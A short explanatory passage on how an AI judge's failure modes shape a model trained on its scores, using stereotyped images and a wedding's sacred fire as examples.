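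The effect would probably also depend on how the judge fails. If a judge scores stereotyped pictures higher, training on its scores would push a model toward stereotypes. If a judge overlooks the sacred fire, it would give similar scores to wedding pictures with and without the fire, so training on its scores wouldn't teach the model to add it.
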